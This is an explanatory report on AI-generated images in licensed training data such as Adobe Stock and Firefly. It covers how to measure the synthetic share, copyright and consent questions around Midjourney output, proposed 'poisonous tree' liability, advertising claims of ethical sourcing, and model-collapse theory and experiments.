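Adobe's 5% figure for AI-generated images in the early Firefly model's training data was well below the roughly 14% of its library that carried the AI label in April 2024. For Firefly Image Model 5, the public numbers give only an upper limit on the share of images with that label. Adobe trained the model on more than a billion images, and its library held roughly 400 million labelled items in October 2025. Even if Adobe had used all of them, they would have made up less than 40% of the training set. The labelled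 share could be as low as zero, and any unlabelled AI-generated images would add to the total.

Measuring the AI-generated share of a training set would require dividing the number of AI-generated items by the total, with each item weighted by how often the model saw it. Only the developer has the list of what it used. Adobe very likely has most of the data it needs, because it could hardly calculate the Firefly bonuses described in its contributor FAQ without recording which contributions it considered for training and which of those were labelled as AI-generated. Adobe could use that record and its list of training images to publish a minimum share, then test a random sample of the unlabelled images to estimate how many AI-generated images the minimum misses.

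When the aggregator and the developer are separate companies, each may lack information needed to calculate the AI-generated share of the items the developer selected. The aggregator has the labels and the contributors' accounts but may not know which items were selected, and the developer may not have the labels unless the contract requires the aggregator to supply them with the files.

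## Legal argument: whether a licence for an AI-generated work carries consent

Even if a developer knows how many AI-generated images it trained on, it still needs to know whether it had permission to use them, which depends on what rights the contributors could grant. Suppose the contributor in the harbour example made the image with Midjourney, then uploaded it to Adobe Stock and ticked the box marking it as AI-generated.

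### What the contributor can grant

In the United States, only a human can be the author of a copyrighted work. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this by trying to register a picture with his AI system as its sole author. He lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to the *AI Copyright Lawsuit Tracker* (2026). Thaler had disclaimed any human contribution, so the case did not settle how much a person must do to count as the author of an AI-assisted picture. The Copyright Office addressed that question in January 2025, in the second part of its report on AI, and concluded that typing prompts is not enough with current tools, even after many revisions, but that people can own what they add themselves, such as creative retouching.

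On that view, someone who typed a description and picked the best result probably has no copyright in the harbour image. Anyone could copy it, including a developer without a licence. The contributor's agreement with Adobe still works as a contract, since it delivers the file and a set of promises, but there may be no copyright for it to license.

If the image reproduces part of somebody's photograph, the photographer has rights in that part and the contributor cannot license them. Adobe's good faith would not protect it from an infringement claim. In *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (2017), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley cites a company that printed a list on T-shirts after paying the person it believed had written it. The company was still liable because it had paid the wrong person.

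Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), users own their images "to the fullest extent possible under applicable law", so the contributor may not own the picture at all. Any ownership is also subject to other people's rights. Midjourney gives no warranty of title or non-infringement, and users must cover its costs if their images lead to a claim. The contributor therefore promises Adobe that the picture infringes nobody's rights without any such promise from Midjourney, and could owe money to both companies if the promise proves wrong.

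The Decoder reported in 2024 that Midjourney's terms banned AI training. The version in force since 27 May 2026 does not expressly ban training with the images, but it forbids using the service to develop or offer competing products. A contributor who sells harbour pictures probably does not break that rule, because the developer builds the rival generator. Midjourney might have a better argument against someone who uploaded images mainly to earn a training bonus. Its claim would be against the contributor for breach of contract, since Adobe does not accept Midjourney's terms by licensing an image. Midjourney also forbids users to intentionally mislead people about an image's nature or source, so a contributor who knowingly passes an image off as a photograph breaks both Midjourney's and Adobe's rules.

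The contributor's warranty to Adobe covers the picture itself, not the generator's training, so the contributor can honour it without knowing whose photographs Midjourney was trained on. Those photographers are not party to any contract in the chain.

### The case that the claim survives

A developer can argue that it licensed every file it used and infringed no rights of the photographers whose work trained Midjourney. Training on the harbour image involves copying that image, but not the photographs Midjourney learned from, unless the image reproduces one of them. Copyright protects the expression in a particular photograph, not a style or the general look of a harbour at dusk.

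American courts have mostly accepted this reasoning in other settings. They have let software companies copy a rival's program to study how it works, as long as the finished product contained none of the rival's protected code. Lemley describes a general rule that courts refuse to block or punish the sale of a non-infringing product because its maker copied a work while creating it. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) argues that courts should depart from that rule for AI, but acknowledges that judges have traced where protected expression went and paid little attention to how the defendant made the new work.

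Midjourney's own training may also have been lawful. In slides from July 2026, the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarised three American rulings on fair use in AI training. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* found that training a language model was fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta won on fair use, although the judge thought such training would usually be unlawful and blamed the result on how the plaintiffs had argued their case. Ross Intelligence lost in the trial court, and Claims Journal reported that the appeals court upheld the ruling in September. None of the three cases involved an image generator, so they are only a rough guide to Midjourney's chances. If Midjourney wins on fair use, its training broke no copyright law, and a developer that trains on its images inherits no legal defect from that training.

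A defender might add that human photographers learn from other people's pictures without asking permission. Few people would say that a stock photograph lacks consent because the photographer had studied Ansel Adams.

### The case that it fails

These arguments help show that the developer broke no law, but not that the upstream photographers agreed to anything. A developer that relies on fair use to excuse Midjourney's training effectively concedes that consent was missing.

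The photographers can also lose money without anyone copying a particular picture. A customer who licenses the AI-generated harbour no longer needs a photograph of one, and a model trained on that image can produce similar pictures for other customers. The judge in *Kadrey* was worried about this kind of competition, in which a model floods the market with substitutes for the works it was trained on. A rival photographer could also take customers, but could photograph the harbour without using anyone else's pictures, whereas the generator needed pictures like theirs to produce anything. The objection is that the photographers' pictures were used to replace them without anyone asking or paying them.

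Critics sometimes call this route data laundering, because a developer gets the value of unlicensed work through a source whose paperwork is in order. In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Cedric Whitney and Justin Norman trace a similar route for synthetic faces. The generators that produce them learned from real faces, often scraped or scanned with doubtful consent. Whitney and Norman argue that each added step makes it harder to trace the original people, who cannot object to a use they don't know about. They do see promise in synthetic data that communities generate for their own purposes.

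Mukherjee and Chang apply the idea to copyright. An American plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Suppose a developer trains a generator on copyrighted pictures, filters out its obvious copies and uses the rest to train a second generator, which helps to train a third. A photographer would struggle to show either access or similarity in the third model, even if her work had contributed to it. Mukherjee and Chang call this "copyright laundering" and treat it as deliberate. A developer that licenses a stock library may have no such plan, but training on the library's AI-generated images can make it just as hard for photographers to prove access or similarity.

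### Mukherjee and Chang's proposal

Anirban Mukherjee, who runs the firm Avyayam Holdings, and Hannah Chang, a marketing professor at Singapore Management University, propose a new rule of evidence. They adapt it from the "fruit of the poisonous tree" doctrine in criminal law, under which American courts exclude evidence that police found through an illegal search. In their version, an unlawfully trained model is the tree, and the models later developers build from its output are the fruit.

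The rule would apply only after a court had found that the original developer's training infringed copyright and that no defence, such as fair use, excused it. Mukherjee and Chang give the trial ruling against Ross as an example. In one passage they require only a "demonstrably" infringing model, which would cover many more cases, but elsewhere they insist on a judgment. A case that settles before judgment would therefore not trigger the rule. Anthropic settled *Bartz*, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) marks partial settlements in the record companies' suits against the music generators Suno and Udio.

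The plaintiff would then have to show that the defendant's model was "principally derived" from the infringing one. This is clearest when the developer started from the infringing model's weights, merged them into its own model, or trained its model to imitate the infringing one. The term also covers a model that got a "material portion" of its training data from the infringing one. If only one component of a large model depends on that data, the court could treat that component separately.

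After that showing, the court would presume that the later model was tainted, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the burden should shift because only the developer has the records. They compare this to a rule in American patent law that can require a manufacturer accused of using a patented process to prove that it used a different one.

A developer could rebut the presumption in two ways. It could prove an independent, lawful lineage by producing a "Provenance Packet" containing a list of every training file with its digital fingerprint, the licences for outside data, and the model's version history. Or it could prove that it had removed the earlier model's influence, either by retraining from scratch on clean data or by using "unlearning" techniques. Independent auditors would have to verify the result, and filtering out obvious copies would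 not be enough.

A developer that failed could face a ban on the affected component, a temporary ban on the whole model to cancel its head start, or an order to pay royalties or hand over profits. In exceptional cases, courts could order the model destroyed. The proposal would not change how fair use applies when a developer copies human work, so a generator whose training was fair use would never count as a poisonous tree.

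### Whether a 5% share would be enough

Adobe's figure of 5% for the early Firefly model would probably not meet the test. Mukherjee and Chang set no percentage, but they exclude incidental influence and look for a substantial share of the data. The 5% also covered images from several companies' tools, and a judgment against Midjourney would count only against Midjourney's images. If those made up half of the AI-generated images, they would be 2.5% of the training set. A developer that sampled Adobe Stock evenly in March 2026 would be at greater risk. Labelled AI images were 48% of the library, so a generator responsible for half of them would account for about 24% of the corpus.

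A small share of AI images could still matter if the developer concentrated them in one stage of training. Developers often finish with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples to teach a particular skill or style. If a developer trained a model on a billion images and then fine-tuned it on 10 million from Midjourney, the Midjourney images would be about 1% of the total but all of the fine-tuning set. Mukherjee and Chang count reliance at that stage. An Adobe employee told contributors that AI images enhanced the training data, but Adobe has published nothing that shows whether those images gave Firefly an ability it would otherwise have lacked.

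Because Adobe does not ask contributors which tool they used, a photographer would find it hard to show that a material portion of the data came from Midjourney. If she did, perhaps with metadata obtained through the court, the same missing record would make it hard for Adobe to prove a clean lineage. Its contributor licences would be of limited use, since they contain no permission from the people whose work trained the generator. Removing the labelled images and retraining would be a more promising answer, but expensive.

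### Lemley's objection

Lemley wrote in 2017, before image generators were in wide use, but his argument applies to proposals of this kind. He points out that a court could trace almost any product back to some wrong, and that the law has to stop somewhere. Areas of intellectual property law draw the line differently. Trade secret law goes furthest, since a company that steals a secret can be liable for products that do not contain it. In one case, Lemley notes, the owner recovered from both the company that took the secret and the company that bought it. That is perhaps the nearest precedent for pursuing a developer over an upstream company's conduct. Copyright law generally does not reach products that don't infringe.

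Lemley thinks copyright's approach is broadly right. He would extend liability to products made through infringement only when the infringement was wilful and would otherwise probably go undetected or unremedied, and would resist it when the defendant had added a great deal of value. Trade secret theft often meets those conditions because it is deliberate and hidden. Applying the doctrine more widely could suppress valuable products because of how someone made them, and would give owners control over creative work they did not do.

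Firefly would be a poor candidate under these criteria. Adobe knew it was training on AI images, but no court had ruled that the generators' training infringed copyright, so its conduct is hard to call wilful infringement. A model trained on a billion images also has value far beyond any one photographer's contribution. Only the detection criterion favours the photographers, because they would have little chance of discovering what happened.

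Mukherjee and Chang reply that nobody could apply Lemley's test at every step of a long chain of models. Automated systems pass the data along, so intent is hard to assign, and no one can measure how much each earlier work contributed. They would replace the test with a single judgment about the first model. Their point about measuring contributions is sound, but their point about intent is weaker for stock libraries, where identifiable people decide whether to include AI images, as Adobe's staff did.

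Lemley's reasoning also assumes that the infringer and the maker of the later product are usually the same company. In the licence chain, Midjourney did the copying and Adobe trained the later model. Holding Adobe liable for that copying would give developers a strong reason to ask how contributors' tools were built, but it would also penalise a company for another's conduct before anyone had established that the conduct was unlawful. Requiring a judgment first would reduce that unfairness but not remove it, because the developer may have finished training years before the judgment. Mukherjee and Chang accept that their rule is not part of existing copyright law, and it would be a large change for a court to make without legislation.

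### The suits over upstream generators

According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), the first major suit by film studios against an AI developer came in June 2025, when Disney and Universal sued Midjourney. The court in California later combined the case with one from Warner Bros. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreement on how Midjourney must hand over the data it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. The studios' lawyers and experts will receive complete copies, including captions and metadata, and a sworn statement that Midjourney left nothing out, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

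Midjourney has also asked the court to dismiss the claim that it contributed to infringement by its users. It relies on the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling for Cox, a broadband provider that lower courts had held liable for its customers' file-sharing (Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision*, 2026). The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). The motion was still pending in mid-October, when PayAuthors published its report. The motion does not address whether Midjourney's own training was lawful, which matters more for licensed corpora.

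In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, visual artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in January 2023 over training on LAION, a dataset of about five billion scraped images. As of May 2026, the judge had scheduled the trial for 8 September, and *LLM / Copyright* described it as the first American copyright trial over AI and visual art. Getty Images also sued Stability AI in early 2023, alleging that it had copied 12 million pictures. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) still listed Getty's American case in July. In Getty's English case, the High Court ruled in November 2025 that Stability's model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures. Getty had already dropped its English claim about the training.

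In July 2026 the car photography company Evox sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

A judgment against Midjourney or Stability would not automatically cancel contributors' licences or turn every image from their tools into an infringing copy. A stock image that reproduces a protected character is already a problem, whatever a court decides about training. Destroying a generator, as Getty requested in its original American complaint, would not remove its existing images from stock libraries or from later models' training data. But after such a judgment, developers could no longer argue that the upstream training was lawful, and would find it harder to describe those images as responsibly sourced. If courts adopted Mukherjee and Chang's rule, the judgment would also trigger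 it. A win for the generators would remove much of the legal objection but would not resolve the objection over consent.

The training-data order could have a more immediate effect. Midjourney released version 4 in November 2022, a month before Adobe Stock announced that it accepted AI images, so the order covers the models that made most of the Midjourney images a contributor could have submitted. The data goes to the studios' lawyers and experts, not the public, but filings or testimony could reveal enough for stock photographers to learn whether their work was in it.

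### When "ethically sourced" could mislead

Copyright law concerns whether a developer had the right to use protected work, while the law on deceptive advertising concerns what buyers were led to believe. A developer could therefore comply with copyright law and still mislead customers, for instance by advertising that every artist behind its model had agreed to the use of their work. It could also infringe copyright without deceiving customers about its sources, if it made no claim about them.

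The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. As *Real Risks of Fake Data* notes, the FTC does not have to prove intent. A developer that bought an unlabelled library and believed humans had made everything in it could therefore still face a deception claim.

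"Ethically sourced" has no settled legal meaning for AI models, so its meaning depends heavily on context. Buyers are most likely to take it as a statement about artists when a developer uses it while criticising companies that scrape the web. If the developer knows that a meaningful part of its data came from generators trained on scraped work, failing to say so could mislead buyers. The omission is also likely to be material if customers chose the product, or paid more for it, because of how artists were treated. The case against the developer would be much weaker if a few unlabelled images had slipped past reasonable checks than if it had knowingly included millions.

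Narrower wording carries less risk. "Trained on licensed content" is accurate if the licences are sound, and many buyers may understand it as a statement about contracts. In Rebecca Tushnet's view, Adobe had no duty to disclose its training data as long as it was not misleading consumers, but that condition is harder to satisfy when the same company also advertises its respect for creators. Disclosing how much of the training data is AI-generated would largely solve the problem. So would defining the claim by a published standard that the developer meets, such as the one from the certifier Fairly Trained, which has a rule on synthetic data.

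The FTC's strongest remedy, ordering a company to delete its models, would be difficult to use here. The agency has imposed it in settlements with companies that trained models on deceptively collected personal data, including the photo app Everalbum and the weight-loss service Kurbo. Whitney and Norman warn that synthetic data weakens this remedy, because the developer may never have collected anything from the people whose data shaped the model. A developer that licensed the harbour image did not deceive the photographers, since it had no dealings with them. If it deceived anyone, it was its customers, and an order to correct the advertising would be the more natural remedy. Because the deletion orders came from settlements, courts have not tested how much further the FTC could go.

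## Theory: what repeated training on model output does to error

Training on an AI-generated picture can make a model worse even if the picture's documentation is flawless. Generators learn their subjects imperfectly, and a model trained on their output also learns their mistakes. If another model is then trained on that model's output, the mistakes may add up.

Researchers have calculated how repeated training on model output affects error in models simple enough for exact mathematics. Some have proved that the damage stays small however many generations of models follow one another. Others have proved that a fixed synthetic share of as little as 1% limits accuracy, even with more data. Both results are sound, and how far each applies to a licensed corpus depends mostly on where the synthetic data came from.

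### Estimating one average again and again

Suppose a forester measures 100 trees to estimate the average height of a forest. The estimate will miss the true average, because a different 100 trees would have given a slightly different answer. Its variance, the average squared error over many repetitions, describes the typical size of the miss. Let the variance of this first estimate be 1 unit.

The estimate can serve as a simple generative model. It draws 100 imaginary tree heights at random around the estimated average, with the same spread as real trees. A second forester makes a new estimate from data that includes the imaginary trees, generates 100 more, and so on.

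In the set-up known as replace, each generation trains only on the previous model's output. The second forester averages the 100 imaginary trees. Because the number of trees and their spread are the same, this average differs from the first estimate by about as much as the first estimate differed from the true average. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, giving the second estimate a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Each further generation adds another 1.

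In the set-up known as accumulate, each generation trains on all earlier data, including the original real data. The second forester now has 200 trees. The 100 real ones average exactly to the first estimate. The 100 imaginary ones average to the first estimate plus a new miss, which has a variance of 1. Pooling the two groups halves the new miss, which divides its variance by four, so the second estimate has a variance of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. In the third generation, the new trees are a third of the pool and add 1/9. The total variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

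| Generation | Replace | Growing synthetic set | Accumulate | Real share under accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 10% |

The "growing synthetic set" column is for a forester who discards all earlier data but generates more imaginary trees each time, 200 for the second generation, 300 for the third and so on. The variance is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows slowly but without limit. By generation 10 this forester has as many trees as the one who accumulates, but nearly twice the variance. The accumulating forester has lower variance because they keep the real trees and the early imaginary ones, which are closest to the real ones.

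Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the result for the accumulate case in linear regression, which predicts an outcome by multiplying each input by a learned weight and adding the results. With d inputs, T examples per generation and random noise of variance σ² in the outcomes, the first model's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Each later generation's error is this value multiplied by the figure in the table. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already derived the 1, 2, 3 pattern for the replace case.

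Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extended both patterns to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, for large samples. They also restate the limit in terms of data, showing that however many generations pass, the accumulating model is at least as accurate as one trained on 60% of the original real data alone.

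That is reassuring about runaway error but less so about the value of the extra data. At generation 10 the accumulated pool is ten times its original size, but the variance is 55% higher than at the start. Ten times as many real trees would have cut the variance to a tenth of its starting value. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026) make the general point in *From Collapse to Improvement* that training again on a model's output cannot improve the estimate unless fresh real data is added.

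The limit also depends on the kind of model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that models trained on accumulating data stay close to the truth, even as the real share shrinks towards zero, if a small change in a model's parameters makes only a small, smooth change in the probabilities it assigns. They believe that neural networks mostly satisfy such conditions, at least approximately, but they also construct models that do not. In one case, the model trained on real data is excellent, but its immediate successor has a fixed chance of being bad, even though the real data is still in the training set.

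### A floor that more data does not lower

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens in a single round of training as the corpus grows but its synthetic share stays fixed. The paper defines synthetic data as any training data that follows a different distribution from the real data. Its main setting is again linear regression, where real and synthetic examples have the same kinds of inputs but different rules connect those inputs to the outcomes. The mismatch, c², is the average squared gap between the two rules' answers to the same input.

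They show that the error on real test data is the sum of three terms. Bias is the error that comes from constraining the model too tightly to fit the real rule. Variance is the error that comes from learning from a limited, noisy sample. The extra term depends on the synthetic share and the mismatch, and is zero if the two rules agree. When the inputs are isotropic (uncorrelated and equally variable), the fit has no added constraints and examples far outnumber inputs, the bias disappears and the sum is approximately:

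error ≈ σ²·d/n + p²·c²

Here n is the number of training examples and p is the share of them that is synthetic. More data shrinks the first part, the error of a clean corpus, but does not change the second.

In the forest example, suppose a faulty generator makes the imaginary trees a metre too tall. If they are 5% of a very large pool, the pooled average is 5 centimetres too high, and measuring more trees in the same proportions will not correct it. This error is proportional to the synthetic share, so the squared error is proportional to the square of that share.

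With both the noise variance and the mismatch set to 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Synthetic share | Floor | Examples per input at which the clean error equals the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 400 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |

At a 5% share and 400 examples per input, the total error is about 0.005, half of it from the floor. Ten times as much data would lower the error to about 0.00275, but if that larger corpus contained no synthetic data, the error would be 0.00025. A developer who could identify the synthetic 5% would do better to remove it, since training on the remaining 380 examples per input gives an error of about 0.0026. The 50% row is less exact because the approximation assumes many examples per input. At four per input, the full formula gives a total error of 0.67, while the approximation gives 0.5.

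Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, find a similar result for stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small successive adjustments. They prove upper and lower bounds on error that leave a floor of the same form, the share squared times the mismatch, when the developer shuffles real and synthetic examples together. Training on all the synthetic data first and all the real data afterwards removes the floor, because the real data gradually overwrites what the model learned from the wrong rule. To do this, the developer must know which examples are synthetic.

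Scaling up the model does not reliably fix the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues find that larger models usually degrade more when the synthetic data is poor. This pattern can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples, but the error floor remains.

### Why the two results are compatible

In the forest example, the generator is wrong only because its first estimate came from a limited sample. If the first forester had measured 10,000 trees instead of 100, the imaginary trees would have centred on almost the right height. Dohmatob and colleagues show in an appendix that the same applies to regression models trained on their predecessors' output. In these models, the mismatch is the sum of the earlier models' sampling errors, so both the mismatch and the floor shrink as each generation gets more data. The floor stays fixed only if the generator has an error that does not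 shrink, such as always making trees a metre too tall.

The results also address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues find that error does not grow without limit as generations pass, while Dohmatob and colleagues find that it does not keep falling towards zero as the corpus grows. Both findings hold for the accumulating forester, whose variance stays between 1 and 1.645.

Both results depend on assumptions that a real corpus may break. The π²/6 limit requires that the original real data stays in the training set, each generation adds the same amount of synthetic data, every example gets equal weight, and the model can represent the true distribution. The permanent floor requires that neither the synthetic share nor the mismatch between synthetic and real data shrinks as the corpus grows, and that the developer mixes the two kinds of data without distinguishing them.

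In an intermediate case, each round of training combines fresh real data with output from the latest model. Bakshi and Chakraborty, using a simplified language model, and Dohmatob and colleagues, using regression, reach essentially the same result. If the training set stays the same size and the synthetic share is p, the error settles at about 1/(1 − p²) times that of an all-real set of equal size. A 5% synthetic share raises the error by about 0.25%, a 50% share raises it by a third, and a 90% share multiplies it by more than five. Bakshi and Chakraborty add that the error falls to zero if the training set grows without limit and the real share stays above some fixed level.

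### Eight definitions of model collapse

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differing definitions of "model collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, annotated 28 research publications by hand and found eight definitions in use. In an appendix, they judge whether the regression problem that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied counts as collapse under each definition.

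| What counts as collapse | Accumulate | Replace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Error on real data rises quickly and severely | No | Yes |
| 2. Error on real data rises at all, compared with training on real data alone | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Error grows without limit over generations | No | Yes |
| 4. Outputs lose their variety | No | No |
| 5. Extra data stops reducing error at the expected rate | Yes | Yes |
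| 6. Distinct kinds of real example vanish or blur together | No | No |
| 7. Rare kinds of real example vanish | No | No |
| 8. Outputs include things that real data would never contain | No | No |

So from identical mathematics, one researcher can report that accumulating data "avoids model collapse" and another that it "causes model collapse". The same disagreement has arisen over an experiment. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive generators of face images and found that a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation, then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

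Definitions can shift within a paper as well. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who popularised the term, defined early collapse as the loss of rare examples and late collapse as the blurring together of distinct kinds. They also proved that error grows without limit when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to its own output. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this error grows because the curve's centre drifts away from its true value, as the forester's estimate does under replace. The curve also loses its rare values, but that loss does not make the error grow.

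Dohmatob and colleagues describe model collapse as a "critical performance degradation" and say that a 1% synthetic share can cause it. In the worked example, a 1% share adds 0.0001 to the error, which a developer would notice only with an enormous corpus. The mathematics supports the claim that extra data eventually stops helping, but the strong wording could easily lead a reader to think that the model stops working.

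Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that severe or unlimited growth in error is unlikely for models trained on data that accumulates, but that the loss of rare material is a real problem. They also argue that the replace scenario is unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Rylan Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulate paper, so their verdict is not neutral, but the argument about deletion is persuasive and applies at least as well to a stock library.

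### What the theory predicts for a licensed corpus

A licensed corpus usually keeps its older, human-made material as it grows. Adobe Stock, for example, still holds photographs from the two decades before it accepted AI images. Such a corpus is much closer to the accumulate case than the replace case, and it also receives new human work, which the π²/6 calculation leaves out. Runaway error is therefore unlikely as long as the developer keeps training on the older material. A contract covering only a music service's newest releases would lose some of that protection, particularly if the developer discarded the previous year's tracks each time.

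Developers also train on samples from large libraries. Dey and Donoho simulated an accumulating pool from which each generation trains on a random subset of constant size. Over 100 generations the variance rose well above the π²/6 limit and seemed to level off, but they could not rule out a continued slow rise. The simulation added no new real data, so it is probably too pessimistic for a stock library.

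Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, come closest to describing a growing library. In every round, their corpus keeps everything it already had and gains a batch of real data and a batch of output from the latest model. They prove that the model still converges to the truth. After t rounds, the error is at most a constant times 1/t raised to a power, which is the smaller of the share of real data in each round's additions and the rate at which the model would learn from clean data.

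If the clean rate is 1/2, for example, a real share above one half does not slow learning. At a real share of 25%, 100 rounds would reduce the guaranteed error to about a third of its starting value, compared with a tenth on clean data. According to Bauernschmitt's figures and the earlier forum count, labelled AI images made up roughly half of what Adobe Stock added between October 2025 and March 2026. That would put the real share near the threshold in this example, but models of complicated data such as photographs probably learn more slowly, in which case a lower real share would be enough. These are worst-case guarantees, so an actual model could do better.

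This work is hard to apply to stock libraries mainly because it assumes that the synthetic data comes from the model's own predecessors, and so improves as the model does. Contributors to Adobe Stock mostly use other companies' generators, and improving Firefly does not improve those. Wang and colleagues consider a similar case, in which the real data is itself biased. If the bias stays the same, the model converges to the biased distribution. An unlabelled Midjourney image that the developer files as a photograph has this effect, because it changes what counts as real data in training.

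The permanent floor is therefore the better guide for images from outside generators, and it depends heavily on the synthetic share. Halving the share cuts the floor to a quarter. At the 5% Adobe reported for the early Firefly model, the floor is 0.0025 times the mismatch. For a model trained on an even sample of Adobe Stock in March 2026, when labelled AI images made up 48%, it would be about 0.23 times the mismatch, roughly 90 times higher.

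Labels also let a developer use Li and Zou's remedy, which depends on knowing which examples are synthetic. Adobe, for example, could train on its labelled AI images first and finish on photographs. Unlabelled AI images would remain mixed in with the photographs and would still set an error floor, though probably a much lower one. Fine-tuning on AI images last would reverse the order that Li and Zou recommend and would probably pull the model towards the upstream generators.

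Other theorists are more cautious about how much human work is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a geometric measure of the distance between probability distributions and concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier results implied. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies the models behind many image generators, which learn to turn random noise into pictures step by step. It derives a minimum error for each generation and tracks that error through later ones. In its simulations, the output stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh and real. Training data with a 5% share of model output would meet that condition, but data with a share near half would not.

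### Why the mismatch is unknown

The error floor is a share squared multiplied by a mismatch, and for commercial generators only the share is known even roughly. Researchers choose the mismatch in the regression problems, but in a stock library it depends on which tools contributors used, and Adobe does not ask them. A library that has accepted AI images since 2022 holds output from several versions of each tool, and the early, worse images stay after the tools improve.

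Contributors also affect the mismatch between synthetic and real images by choosing what to upload. They probably discard pictures with six-fingered hands, which reduces it. They may also favour subjects that sell, such as a harbour at sunset rather than in drizzle, which makes the collection less representative of the world. In the regression setting, mismatch means wrong outputs for the same inputs. That definition fits an invented harbour captioned with a real harbour's name, but it fits less well when each picture is plausible and the selection is skewed.

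More training data for the upstream generators would not necessarily eliminate the mismatch. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) separates the sources of error in models that repeatedly train on a mixture of real data and their own output. One source is truncation, cutting short the noising process that the model learns to reverse. Truncation alone makes the output drift progressively away from the real data.

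The effect also depends on whether the generator gets things wrong or leaves them out. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) models synthetic text that contains common knowledge in the right proportions but nothing rarer than a certain cut-off. As the corpus grows, error falls, reaches a plateau and then starts falling again. The plateau ends at a corpus size inversely proportional to the share of real text, so a corpus that is half real must be about twice as large as an all-real one to get past it. This costs the developer time and money, but error does not hit a permanent floor. For a stock library, this suggests that AI images that omit rare subjects, such as a regional type of fishing boat, dilute the photographs that show them. Images that show the boat with the wrong rigging do more lasting damage.

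Developers could roughly measure the mismatch. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, describe the error of a model trained only on substitute data as the sum of a part that shrinks as examples are added and a part that remains however many are added. Adobe could train models on increasingly large sets of its labelled AI images, test each on photographs it knew to be human-made, such as those uploaded before image generators existed, and see where the error levels off. The result would apply only to that mixture of tools and that measure of error, so Adobe would have to repeat the test as contributors changed tools.

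## Training experiments: what contaminated data does to model quality

Regression models can be solved on paper, but neural networks are too complex for that, so researchers train them on model output and measure the loss in quality. Early experiments trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before. Later experiments trained a model once on a mix of real and synthetic data, which is closer to what happens when a developer licenses a stock library.

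### Chains of models

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) started with OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model that Meta had already trained on general text. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they gave the model each 64-token passage from the collection (a token is a word or part of one) and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it generate another, and continued to a ninth generation. They repeated the whole process five times.

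"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which OPT-125M was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles and each later model was fine-tuned on text generated by the one before it. The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means, roughly, that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. When the later models were trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. In another version, the researchers put back a random 10% of the original articles at each generation, and performance fell only slightly. That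 version also made twice as many passes through the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the 10%.

The test was harsh because the model was small and the researchers generated its text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and tends to produce repetitive prose. Penalising repetition made the results worse, doubling the perplexity. Even so, the decline in quality seems to have had a limit. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in the 2023 version of the paper rose at first, then fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

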